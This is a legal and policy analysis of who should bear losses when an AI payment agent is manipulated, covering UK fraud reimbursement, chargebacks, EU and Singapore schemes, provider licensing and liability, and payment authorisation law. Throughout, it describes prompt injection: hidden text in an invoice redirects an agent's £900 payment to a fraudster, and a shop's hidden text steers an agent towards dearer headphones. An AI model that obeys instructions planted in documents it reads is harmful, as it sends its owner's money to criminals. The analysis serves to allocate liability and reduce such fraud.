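The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 20 (July 2024)* contains the binding definition of a scam. Someone must use fraud or dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer into transferring funds" to an account the consumer does not control. The payment must also go to a recipient, or be for a purpose, that the consumer did not intend.

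The invoice case easily meets the second part of the definition, because the owner meant to pay the supplier and the money went to a thief. The first part is harder to meet, because a consumer is an individual, a microenterprise or a small charity, and the fraudster deceived a piece of software. The owner was not aware of the payment.

The best argument for the owner is that the scheme must already treat one party's deception as another's. A microenterprise can be a company, and a company can be deceived only through whoever acts for it. If a bookkeeper on the staff believes a forged invoice and pays it, the company has a claim. An agent that pays the invoices does the bookkeeper's job, so deceiving it should also count as deceiving the owner. A bank could answer that the law has long treated an employee's acts and beliefs as the employer's, whereas software has no beliefs to attribute. The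 argument is also weaker for an individual, who can be deceived directly.

The definition of authorisation also helps the owner. A customer can consent to a single payment or a series of payments, and a mandate to settle routine invoices looks like consent to a series. The direction's opening recital describes these scams as deceiving "someone", rather than a consumer, into sending money, though a recital would probably not override the definition.

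The guidance suggests the opposite. It describes the scheme as covering a consumer who "has been deceived into granting that authorisation". The owner gave the agent its mandate weeks before the fraudster's email arrived, and nobody deceived the owner into giving it. The legal instruments override the guidance if the two conflict, but a bank that wanted to refuse the claim would quote the guidance.

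The Payment Systems Regulator's closest answer concerns accountants and lawyers who make payments for clients. It said the scheme may apply if the client personally authorised the payment order. An owner who approves each invoice the agent prepares would probably pass this test, and if the forged invoice fools the owner too, the owner has been deceived in the ordinary way. An owner who only set a £1,000 limit may well fail the test, so customers are less likely to be covered the more they delegate.

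If a consumer gives a fraudster control of an account through a fake agent, the scheme does not cover payments the fraudster then makes, although the bank may have to refund them as unauthorised.

A bank could reasonably refuse the invoice claim based on the wording of the rules alone. An ombudsman might still side with the owner, because it considers fairness as well as the rules. Ombudsman decisions are a poor substitute for a clear rule, though, because firms would learn what they owe one complaint at a time.

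### What an amendment would need

The regulator could probably close the gap without a new Act of Parliament. The 2023 Act defines a qualifying case as a payment order carried out over Faster Payments "subsequent to fraud or dishonesty", and it does not specify who must be deceived. The requirement that a consumer be deceived comes from the regulator's own instruments, which it can revise after consultation. The revised wording could, for example, refer to deceiving "a consumer, or software acting with the consumer's permission".

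Adding a few words to the scheme would not settle how to prove a claim. Suppose an agent misreads a genuine invoice and sends the money to the wrong account. The scheme should not apply, because nobody has committed fraud, but the bank would see a payment to an unfamiliar account, much as it would in the hidden-text case. The invoice and the agent's log would show the difference, but the agent provider may hold the log, and the scheme does not oblige it to answer a bank's questions. An amended scheme would need either to require providers to hand over records or to presume in the customer's favour when records are missing.

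The duties of care would also need to change. A customer must take notice of a bank's specific warnings, but may never see a warning displayed in a session that an agent is running. It would be harsh to call the customer grossly negligent for missing it.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, with changes taking effect within six months of the decision. The listed topics include claims that take longer than 35 business days and guidance on customer caution. AI agents are not on the list, but the regulator has left room to adjust the scope, so they could still be added.

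### Refunds for card payments, in the EU and in Singapore

Card payments have the most established refund process, known as a chargeback. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, which disputes the payment through the card network on one of a fixed set of grounds, such as fraud or goods that never arrived. The merchant's bank returns the money and takes it from the merchant, who can contest the dispute with evidence such as a delivery receipt. If the merchant has disappeared, the merchant's bank bears the loss. Chargebacks rest on the networks' private rules, but UK credit card customers also have a statutory right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which generally makes the card issuer jointly liable with the seller for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000.

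Chargebacks already cover many purchases made by manipulated agents, because several of the grounds for a dispute depend on what the merchant delivered, not on whether anyone was deceived. If planted text sends an agent to a fake shop and it spends £120 on shoes that never arrive, the customer can dispute the payment for non-delivery just as if they had chosen the shop themselves. This protection fails when a real seller manipulates the agent but delivers what it described. If a shop hides text on its website that persuades agents to buy a £300 pair of headphones instead of a £100 pair, and the headphones arrive as described, the cardholder has no obvious ground for a dispute.

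The European Union has chosen a narrower refund right for bank transfers. Under its planned Payment Services Regulation, a payment firm must refund a consumer tricked by a fraudster posing as that firm, for example in a call that appears to come from the bank's own number. The consumer has to report the fraud to the police and notify the firm, and can lose the refund if grossly negligent. The European Parliament and the Council of member states reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in November 2025. Both must then formally adopt it, and firms get a transition period of well over a year after that, so the refund right will not bind anyone before the second half of 2027.

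The impersonation refund would not help in the invoice case, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The fraudster posed as a supplier, not the bank, and the victim was a business, not a consumer (in EU terms, someone acting outside their trade). Even if the victim were a private individual, it is unclear whether a fake bank message that deceives their agent counts as manipulating the consumer. The negotiators also agreed to treat payments that a fraudster initiates or alters as unauthorised. That rule might help more if planting new bank details counts as altering the payment.

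Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, assigns losses from phishing scams according to which firm failed in its duties. It covers scams in which a consumer follows a link to a fake website and enters login details, which the scammer then uses to take money. Banks must send instant alerts about outgoing payments, impose a 12-hour cooling-off period when someone activates a new digital security token, and let customers freeze their accounts at any hour. Phone companies must filter scam text messages. If the bank failed in a duty, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the consumer bears the loss.

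The framework excludes payments that the victim authorised, which would rule out most of the UK's APP fraud. It also excludes the attack using hidden text in the invoice, because nobody entered login details on a fake site. A case in which an agent typed its owner's password into a fake banking page would come much closer to being covered, although the rules assume that a human did the typing. The order in which the framework assigns liability may matter more for agents than its current scope. Regulators could add agent providers to that order, give them duties such as filtering hidden text, and make them pay when they neglect those duties.

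| Scheme | Who pays first | What triggers the refund | Does it reach a manipulated agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement | The customer's bank, which recovers half | A criminal deceives a consumer into a transfer | Doubtful unless the customer approved the payment |
| Card chargeback | The merchant, through its bank | A listed ground, such as non-delivery | Often, but not if a real seller delivers what it described |
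| EU impersonation refund (not yet in force) | The consumer's payment firm | A fraudster poses as that firm | Not in the invoice case, and unclear otherwise |
| Singapore's framework | The bank or phone company that breached a duty | A consumer enters login details on a fake site | Not in the invoice case |

### Careless delegation

If the UK scheme were extended to agents, banks would again worry that customers who are sure of a refund would be careless, this time in choosing their agents. Frontier Economics found no evidence that consumers had become less careful under the existing scheme, which is somewhat reassuring. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the scheme existed, and the rest could not have become careless because of it. Extending the scheme to agents could make it better known, because agent providers would have a strong reason to advertise that banks refund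 their customers' losses.

The present exceptions would also do little to discourage customers from delegating payments recklessly. None of the four duties of care concerns choosing an agent or setting limits for it, so a customer who gave an unknown agent unlimited access might not have breached any of them. Banks told the evaluators that the exception is already hard to use. A condition the customer can check in advance would work better than arguing about negligence afterwards. For example, full reimbursement could depend on the customer having set a spending limit, and those who had not could face a larger excess.

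Fraudulent claims are harder to deal with. A customer could hide text in an invoice to make their own agent pay an accomplice, then ask the bank for a refund. The scheme excludes complicit customers, and firms have so far rejected only 0.5% of claims by value on this ground, although a few suspect more complicity than they can prove. Faking an agent's deception is easier than faking a person's, because it requires only a document rather than a story that holds up under questioning, and the customer could truthfully say that they never saw the payment go out.

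### Losses at machine speed

A criminal who deceives people usually has to work on them one at a time, while one piece of hidden text might fool thousands of copies of the same agent within minutes. If it diverted £900 from each of 10,000 microbusinesses, the refunds would come to £8m after a £100 excess on each claim, split equally between the businesses' banks and the firms that received the money. The £85,000 cap would not reduce this total because it applies to each claim separately. If the fraudster had opened all the receiving accounts at one small e-money firm, that firm alone would owe £4m.

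The regulator chose the cap partly to protect firms' finances, but it was considering large individual losses rather than many small ones at once. Most firms have coped with the scheme so far. Among those for which the evaluators had figures, one saw its reimbursement costs rise by the equivalent of 2.6% of its revenue, and smaller and growing firms found the burden heaviest. A single attack on a popular agent could do more damage than that to a small receiving firm. This risk is a stronger reason to limit what one firm can owe for one attack, or to require such firms to hold insurance, than to leave the loss with 10,000 customers, who are no better able to stop the attack.

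The opposite weakness appears when many customers each lose a small amount, because the excess was designed for one deceived person. If each of the 10,000 businesses lost £9 to the hidden text, any bank that applied the full excess would refund nothing. The customers would lose £90,000 between them, and neither set of firms would have a financial reason to look for the cause. Frontier Economics found that firms outside the old voluntary code applied an excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% at firms that had signed it.

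### Whether firms would refuse agents

A bank that must pay for agents' mistakes might refuse to deal with agents. Some firms and other interested parties told the evaluators that the existing scheme could lead payment firms to drop riskier customers. The evaluation found no clear sign of firms leaving the market in the first year. But turning away an agent may cost a bank very little compared with dropping a customer and losing the whole relationship.

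Banks may refuse to deal with AI agents if they have to reimburse customers, though reimbursement would not be the only cause. Large US banks blocked outside agents while also trying to make customers responsible for the losses. UK banks have less freedom to block agents because they need a justified reason, such as evidence of fraud, to deny access to a licensed open banking firm that has the customer's consent. They can still block an agent that logs in with the customer's own password. Customers might be safer if they did, because this is the method of access that makes it hardest for a bank to tell who is acting.

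A receiving firm cannot avoid the liability by refusing payments from agents. It normally does not know whether a person or software sent an incoming payment, and it would owe half of the refund either way. It can, however, check the accounts that collect the money more closely, as receiving firms did when the scheme began.

### The invoice case in pounds

If the regulator had amended the definition and the owner reported the £900 loss on a Monday morning, the owner's bank would alert the receiving firm within two hours. Unless it needed more information, the bank would refund the owner by the following Monday. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Requirement 1 (July 2024)* (2024) sets out how the firms divide the cost.

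If the bank applies the full £100 excess, the owner gets £800 and each firm pays £400. If the bank waives the excess, the owner gets the full £900, but the receiving firm may still calculate its half as though the excess applied, in which case it pays £400 and the bank pays £500.

Any money the receiving firm freezes reduces these amounts. If £300 were still in the fraudster's account after the bank had refunded the owner £800, the two firms would share it and each would lose £250. The owner would recover part of the £100 excess only if the firms first got back everything they had paid.

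Under the current definition, the bank can probably reject the claim. It can still choose to refund the owner, but the receiving firm does not have to share the cost of a voluntary refund. The receiving firm also owes nothing if the bank rejects the claim and the ombudsman later orders the bank to pay.

| Outcome | Owner loses | Owner's bank pays | Receiving firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme applies, with the full excess | £100 | £400 | £400 |
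| The scheme applies, with no excess | £0 | £500 | £400 |
| The scheme does not apply, but the bank refunds in full | £0 | £900 | £0 |
| The scheme does not apply, and nobody refunds | £900 | £0 | £0 |

The definition's wording therefore matters to the banks as well as to the owner. A bank that refunds the owner in full currently pays £900, and the firm that gave the fraudster an account pays nothing. If the scheme applied, the bank would pay £400 or £500.

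The agent provider pays nothing in any of these outcomes, although its software followed the hidden text. Payment firms have a similar complaint about ordinary scams. According to figures cited by Frontier Economics, 69% of APP fraud cases begin on online platforms, and those platforms do not contribute to refunds under the scheme. Banks can close mule accounts and hold suspicious transfers, but they cannot fix an agent that obeys instructions in an invoice.

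## The view that the agent's provider should be licensed and liable

A company that starts bank transfers for UK customers as a business already needs a licence, whether a person or an AI model chooses the transfers. Supporters of provider liability would extend that requirement to every company offering a payment agent. They would also make the company repay the customer, or the bank that refunded the customer, when someone manipulates the agent. Under existing law, some providers need no licence, and even a licensed one would probably owe the microbusiness owner nothing for the £900 invoice unless the law treats the payment as unauthorised.

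### Why the provider

The provider decides what its agent does with the text of an invoice. The provider can strip out hidden text before the model reads the invoice, or make the agent ask the owner whenever a regular supplier's account number changes. The owner cannot rewrite the agent, and the bank never sees the invoice.

A provider can also see attacks across all its customers. Suppose a fraudster sends the same hidden text to 10,000 businesses that use the same agent but 20 different banks. Each bank has to find about 500 unusual payments in its ordinary traffic, while the provider may have 10,000 copies of the text in its logs and can protect every customer with one update. But the provider first has to learn of the fraud. The agent recorded each payment as a success, and a business owner who discovers the fraud will probably call the bank. If banks could claim their losses from the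 provider, they would have a reason to report the fraud to it quickly.

The provider earns money from the agent, through subscriptions or commission. If providers pay nothing when their agents are fooled, one that spends heavily on defences has higher costs than a careless rival, and customers can't easily tell the two apart. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, noted in a November statement on personal AI agents that suppliers "will always have far more information than their customers do" about the limits and risks of these products (CMA, 2026).

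*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights, makes a similar argument about AI in general. It concludes that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that responsibility should fall on those best able to prevent harm. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and access to a remedy, so its report supports that principle more than any particular rule for payments.

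### When a provider already needs a licence

UK financial regulation licenses activities, and Mills notes that it makes no difference whether a bank, a technology firm or another kind of business carries them out. For bank transfers, the relevant activity is a payment initiation service. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 define this as an online service that, at the customer's request, initiates a payment order from an account held with another firm. An agent that pays invoices from its owner's bank account fits that description closely. Anyone who provides such a service as a business without authorisation commits a criminal offence. The UK took the definition from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, so EU law starts from the same definition.

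The law firm Ashurst nevertheless considers it an open question whether the operator of an agent that helps to start open banking payments needs this authorisation. One difficulty is that an AI company might run the agent but pass finished orders to a licensed open banking firm, which sends them to the bank. According to the consultancy Buckingham Capital Consulting, an AI business can stay outside direct payment regulation if it supplies technology to a regulated institution without providing the payment service itself. It can also register as the representative of a licensed firm, which is then responsible for what the AI business does.

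Card payments work differently because the merchant pulls the money. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard suggests that systems which only store card details or pass them to merchants may not need authorisation, while systems that initiate payments or hold funds in a wallet may need it. The provider of a shopping agent could therefore need authorisation if the agent buys headphones by bank transfer, but not if it buys them by card.

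An agent that logs in with the customer's password is harder to classify. The definition does not depend on how the service reaches the account, so a company whose own servers log in and send transfers has a weak argument that it is not initiating payments. A licensed initiator must also identify itself to the bank, and a company posing as the customer does not. A company whose software runs entirely on the customer's computer has a better argument, because it can claim that it supplied a program and the customer made the payment, much as a browser maker does not provide a payment service.

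Providers of shopping agents might also try to use an exemption for commercial agents, who negotiate or conclude purchases for either the buyer or the seller. Ashurst points out that neither the UK nor the EU rules were written with AI in this role in mind. The exemption would be little use to the invoice agent's provider anyway, because the owner had agreed the purchase before the agent saw the bill.

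| How the agent pays | What the provider does | Does the provider need a UK payment licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer, sent directly | Initiates the payment | Probably |
| Bank transfer, through a licensed partner | Supplies orders or software to the partner | Perhaps not, although the partner does |
| Customer's login, from the provider's servers | Sends the transfer while posing as the customer | Probably |
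| Customer's login, from the customer's computer | Supplies a program | Doubtful |
| Card token | Passes card details to the merchant | Probably not |

### What a licensed initiator must prove and repay

If a customer denies authorising a payment made through an initiator, the customer's bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank can then seek compensation from the initiator, which has to prove that, within its own part of the process, the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded, and was not affected by a technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service. If the initiator is liable, it must compensate the bank immediately. The EU directive divides the loss in the same way.

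This is close to what supporters of provider liability want. The customer deals with a familiar bank and gets the money back quickly, and the burden of proof falls on a company that is likely to hold the agent's logs. An initiator whose agent obeyed a stranger's instruction would struggle to prove that its service was not deficient.

But these rules apply only if the customer did not authorise the payment. If the owner's mandate to settle invoices counts as authorisation, the bank owes no refund under them and has nothing to recover from the initiator. The separate rules on badly executed payments would not help either, because they treat an order as correctly executed if the money reaches the account number in the order, as it did in the invoice case. The UK's compulsory reimbursement scheme also does not require an initiator to pay anything.

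Another duty looks more promising. An initiator may not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of a transaction that the payer has notified to it. The provider would have breached this duty if the owner had approved a payment to the supplier's usual account and the agent had then substituted the fraudster's. But an owner who only told the agent to settle routine invoices below £1,000 never notified it of any particular account, so the duty protects an owner who approves payments better than one who only observes them.

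Splitting the work between companies weakens the customer's position further. A licensed partner that received a finished order from an AI company could prove it handled the order exactly as received. The deception happened in the AI company's software, and if that company needs no licence, it has none of an initiator's duties.

A licence brings some benefits whether or not the agent's payment counts as authorised. The FCA can supervise the provider, the provider must hold insurance, and individuals and microenterprises can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

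### What UK regulators have asked of providers

The FCA announced in March that it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed" for agentic payments, as Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) reported. Mills's first recommendation, in July, was for the FCA to review the use of general-purpose AI tools outside the regulatory perimeter within three to six months, and then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or change nothing. By October the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

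Mills is mostly concerned with chatbots whose answers resemble financial advice, where it is hard to tell when information becomes a recommendation. It is usually easier to tell whether a company has started a payment, so a review on these lines might settle more questions about advice than about invoice agents. His longer-term proposals may matter more for payment agents. He wants the FCA to have greater powers under the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. Such rules could require anyone offering a payment agent to keep logs and compensate customers, even if the agent pays only by card.

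The FCA also works with the CMA, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators would work together as more people use them. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a letter on what the regulators expect of companies launching such agents. Some companies had approached the regulators early, but "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", according to a passage quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026).

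The FCA published its own guidance on 24 November, the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. The regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Albu lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. The FCA warned that it will use its powers against companies that provide regulated services without permission.

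Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that some agents will need authorisation at launch and others will need it later. For example, an agent might compare savings accounts when a customer signs up, then gain the ability to move the money in a later update. That update could suddenly change the provider's legal position, even though the customer still has the same app. The FCA therefore plans to keep assessing these services as they change, and it is inviting companies and policymakers to a "policy sprint" on agents.

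Under the guidance, banks and other regulated firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA also outlined good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits.

The guidance makes it riskier for a technology company to assume that it needs no licence, but it does not change the regulatory perimeter, which the FCA stresses is for Parliament to set. For now, the division of losses still depends on existing law and whatever contracts the companies sign.

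### Suing the provider

A customer who subscribes to an agent has a contract with the provider. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to perform a service for a consumer with reasonable care and skill. The business cannot exclude liability for failing to do so, and it can limit what it pays only if the limit is fair and no lower than the price of the service. A provider that charges £10 a month might try to cap its liability at a year's fees, or £120. A consumer who lost £900 could argue that this cap is unfair, since a stolen payment is the kind of loss one would expect when a payment agent fails.

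The CMA expects providers' terms to match their marketing and to contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. It raised these points with Meta before Muse's launch, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. In the same statement, the CMA urges consumers to check that an agent's permissions match the risks they are prepared to accept. A provider could quote that advice against a customer who had left the agent's permissions unrestricted.

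The microbusiness owner is not a consumer when paying suppliers, so has weaker protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a provider can exclude liability for negligence towards a business if the exclusion is reasonable. Courts consider several factors, including each side's bargaining power. An owner who clicked through standard terms has a decent argument that the exclusion is unreasonable, but would have to take a £900 dispute to court.

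The owner would also have to show that the provider was careless. The provider could answer that no filter stops every attack, so one successful fraud is little evidence of carelessness. The provider would hold much of the evidence about how the agent was built and tested. Under a strict liability rule, the provider would pay whether or not it was at fault, so the owner would not have to prove carelessness.

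Negligence claims outside the contract face another obstacle, because English courts rarely compensate pure financial loss, meaning money lost without injury or property damage, unless the defendant took on responsibility for protecting the claimant from it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about AI harms until February 2026. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, the draft deals with economic harm through professional negligence and the law on false statements. Its examples are a professional who uses AI and a chatbot that gives false information. The invoice agent fits neither example well, because the owner lost money through a payment, not by relying on bad information. A company that invites customers to trust its agent with their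 money has arguably taken on responsibility for that money, though it probably disclaims this in its terms.

Product liability is strict. The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends it to software, including AI, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date.

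The directive would not help the owner, even in the EU. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. The directive's recitals list pure economic loss among the harms that do not trigger liability. Oddly, a family might therefore have a claim if hidden text made a defective agent delete their photographs, but not if it made the agent empty their bank account.

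UK law has the same gap. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers personal injury and certain damage to property. In October, the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, provisionally proposed that software and AI should count as products. Its *Product liability* page also lists compensation for psychiatric harm and for destroyed or corrupted data, but not for stolen money. Another proposal would let courts presume a defect where the claimant would find it exceptionally difficult to prove one. That would suit cases about AI agents if the regime covered the loss. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027.

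A separate review might go further. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government's October budget promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and it is unclear whether tricking an agent without breaking into any system counts as a cyber breach.

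### Agents without a provider and providers without money

An owner with some technical skill can download an open-source agent and run it at home. The volunteers who wrote the code may earn nothing from it, and they cannot see attacks on it or force anyone to install an update. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity for reasons like these. Under provider liability, the owner of such an agent would in effect be its provider and bear the loss. That seems fair for someone who knowingly took responsibility for the agent's security. But if licensed agents cost more because their providers are liable, some customers will choose free ones without understanding that they would bear the loss themselves.

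A small provider may be unable to pay the claims against it. If one attack took £900 from each of 10,000 customers, the provider would owe £9m. At £10 a month each, those customers pay it £1.2m a year, so the attack would cost it seven and a half years' revenue. The provider would probably become insolvent, and most of the claims would go unpaid. The threat of liability also deters such a company less, because it can't lose more than it has. This is why proposals to make providers liable usually include requirements to hold capital or insurance. Having the bank refund customers first would protect them from the provider's insolvency, but would leave the bank with the loss.

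Many providers also build their agents on another company's model. How well the agent resists hidden text depends partly on that model and partly on the provider's own filters and permissions. The provider may have little influence over the developer, and a new version of the model could make the agent easier to fool. If the developer's contract excludes liability, the provider is in the position that the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised. For the harms it covers, the EU directive can make both the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component liable for the whole loss, so the claimant can pursue either one and leave them to divide the cost. Under the same rule, the microbusiness owner would not have to find out whether the model or the filter failed.

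The remaining worry is that licensing would slow innovation and favour large technology companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. Mills warns against rushing to write rules and says that the companies he consulted wanted clarity about the existing framework, not a new one. This is a good argument against requiring a new licence for every agent involved in a payment, but a weaker one against enforcing the present licence, since open banking firms have worked under the payment initiation rules since 2018. Uncertainty also hurts providers, because a bank that cannot recover its losses from them has more reason to turn their agents away.

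### What the owner would get back

If the provider were strictly liable, the owner's bank could refund the £900 by the end of the next business day and claim it from the provider, as it already can for unauthorised payments caused by a licensed initiator's error. The owner would not need to prove how the agent worked. Under current UK law, the owner's best claim against the provider is in contract, and the provider's terms may exclude it.

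Making the provider liable would also give it a reason to prevent fraud. In the invented figures used earlier to find the least-cost avoider, each invoice carried an expected fraud loss of 80p, and a filter costing 2p an invoice stopped nine attacks in ten. A provider that does not bear the loss saves 2p an invoice by leaving the filter out. A liable provider would install it, because its expected cost would fall from 80p an invoice to about 10p (2p for the filter and 8p for the remaining fraud). It could add this cost to its price.

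Whether the provider should pay the whole £900 depends on how good the filter is. With only 8p of expected loss left, a 5p check that catches half of the remaining frauds would not be worthwhile for the bank, because it would save only 4p. If the filter stopped only a third of attacks, about 53p would remain and the same check would save around 27p. But a bank that could recover every pound from the provider would have little reason to make that check, and the firm that opened the fraudster's account would have little reason to look more closely at its customers. With a weak filter, the provider should therefore pay most of the loss and the two payment firms should bear the rest.

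## Whether a manipulated payment counts as authorised

If the microbusiness owner did not authorise the £900 payment, the bank must refund it by the end of the next business day. If the owner did authorise it, the bank has no such duty, and the UK's compulsory reimbursement scheme probably does not cover the payment either, because the fraudster deceived only software. Under current law, a court would probably find that the owner authorised the payment, unless the mandate named the accounts the agent could pay. However, the arguments that the owner did not authorise it are stronger than they first appear, partly because courts have never had to apply the law of agency to an agent that is not a person.

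### What regulation 67 requires

Under regulation 67 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payer authorises a payment by consenting to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent beforehand or, if the bank agrees, afterwards. The payer can also give consent through the payee or a licensed payment initiator. If the payer withdraws consent to a series, later payments in that series are unauthorised.

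An owner who tells an agent to settle routine invoices below £1,000 seems to be consenting to a series of payments. Regulation 67 does not require the owner to know every amount and recipient in advance. Direct debits already vary in amount, although the customer knows which company is collecting the money.

The payer must consent in the form, and by the procedure, agreed with the bank. But the owner set the £1,000 limit in the agent's settings, and the bank may never have seen it. If the agent logs in with the owner's password, the bank will argue that entering the password is the agreed way of consenting. If the agent pays through open banking, the owner must give "explicit consent" to the payment, which is harder to infer from a vague instruction about routine invoices. An owner who switches the agent off in the provider's app has arguably withdrawn consent, but the bank has no way of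 knowing.

The regulations protect customers who give open-ended consent in one situation. If a customer authorises a card payment without fixing the exact amount, and the merchant takes more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask the bank for a full refund. This might help if a hotel charged an agent's card £600 for a £150 room. It would not help the owner, because the right covers only payments started by or through the payee, and £900 was an ordinary amount for an invoice.

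### What the bank must prove

When a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no fault in its own service affected it. Authenticating a payment means checking the payer's identity or credential, which the owner's bank could easily show it did. But under regulation 75, a record that someone used the credential is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The owner can truthfully say that they never agreed to pay that account. The bank would then want to see the mandate, which the owner or the agent provider holds.

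If the payment was unauthorised, the customer usually bears little or none of the loss. The bank can charge the customer up to £35 if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or credential, but nothing if the customer could not have detected the loss, theft or misappropriation before the payment. The customer must report the payment without undue delay after learning of it, and within 13 months.

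Customers who share passwords are in a weaker position. They must take all reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and those who break this duty deliberately or through gross negligence bear the whole loss from an unauthorised payment. A bank could argue that typing a password into an agent is a deliberate breach. Even then, customers who did not act fraudulently owe nothing for payments made after they notified the bank, or for most unauthorised consumer purchases made at a distance. A consumer whose leaked login was used to buy trainers online would therefore keep full protection. The microbusiness owner could not use the exception for distance purchases, because it covers only contracts between traders and consumers.

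### Three readings of one mandate

The instruction to settle routine supplier invoices below £1,000 can be read in three ways. On a broad reading, the owner consented to every payment the agent makes. On a limits reading, the owner consented only to payments that meet the stated conditions, such as the £1,000 ceiling. On a purpose reading, the payment must also serve the owner's purpose of paying a real supplier money that the business owed.

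| Payment | Broad reading | Limits reading | Purpose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text sends £900 to a fraudster | Authorised | Authorised | Unauthorised |
| The agent pays a genuine invoice for £1,400 | Authorised | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
| The agent pays a genuine £900 invoice twice | Authorised | Authorised | Unauthorised |
| The agent pays £900 to an account missing from the owner's approved list | Authorised | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |

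The broad reading would spare banks from ever having to look at the mandate, but it fits regulation 67 poorly. An owner who consented to a series of payments below £1,000 did not consent to one for £1,400, and it would be odd if setting a limit had no legal effect.

Treating a payment as authorised only if it serves the owner's purpose comes closest to what the owner had in mind. But the bank would then have to refund the agent's own mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice, as well as the results of fraud. The bank would also have about a day to decide whether a payment had served its purpose, which the bank usually cannot see.

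The limits reading is the most workable of the three, provided the limits are precise and the bank can see them. A £1,000 ceiling is precise, but a bank and an owner could disagree about whether an invoice from a regular supplier is still "routine" when it gives a new account number.

Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), thinks the main difficulty is deciding when an agent has exceeded the payer's authority. An agent might do so because it invents a fact or goes too far in pursuing its goal. Dowden points out that nobody can allocate liability until this is settled.

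### The deceived customer and the dishonest agent

When one person pays on behalf of another (the principal), English law, like the US rules, distinguishes the actual authority the principal has given the agent from the apparent authority the principal leads others to believe the agent has. If a bank reasonably relied on that apparent authority, the principal cannot deny it afterwards, even if the agent never had permission.

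In the leading modern case, a fraudster deceived Fiona Philipp into transferring £700,000 to two accounts in the United Arab Emirates in 2018. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), the fraudster had posed as someone working for the FCA together with the National Crime Agency. Philipp and her husband went to a branch to make each payment, and each time the bank telephoned her to confirm it. She later argued that Barclays should have refused to pay because it had reason to suspect fraud.

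The court unanimously rejected that argument. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023), it held that a bank has a strict duty to carry out a customer's clear instruction and need not consider whether the payment is wise. Philipp was wrong about who would receive the money, but she did intend to send it. The deception gave her a claim against the fraudster, but her instruction to the bank was still valid. The court said Parliament should decide whether banks should reimburse such victims. Parliament had by then provided for the compulsory scheme, which does not cover international transfers.

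Philipp had relied on earlier cases in which a customer's agent was stealing from the customer. The full judgment, *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, published by the National Archives, explains why those cases are different. A principal gives an agent authority to act honestly in the principal's interests, and that authority does not cover stealing from the principal. In the 1920s, Sir Harold Reckitt gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to sign cheques on his account, and told the bank that the power applied "without restriction". Terrington used one of the cheques towards a Rolls-Royce for himself. The House of Lords held that he had no authority to do this, despite the power's wide wording.

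A bank can rely on a dishonest agent's apparent authority if nothing seems wrong. If the circumstances would lead a reasonable banker to make inquiries, the bank must check with the customer before it pays. If it fails to check and pays without the customer's authority, it cannot take the money from the customer's account. The customer does not have to prove that a check would have exposed the fraud.

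### Which of them the AI agent resembles

The invoice agent looks more like an honest bookkeeper who believes a forged invoice than like Terrington, because it was not acting for its own gain. A bookkeeper who makes an honest mistake while doing the job still has authority to pay, and the *Philipp* judgment treats a clear instruction from an agent with apparent authority in the same way as one from the customer. On this comparison, the owner authorised the payment.

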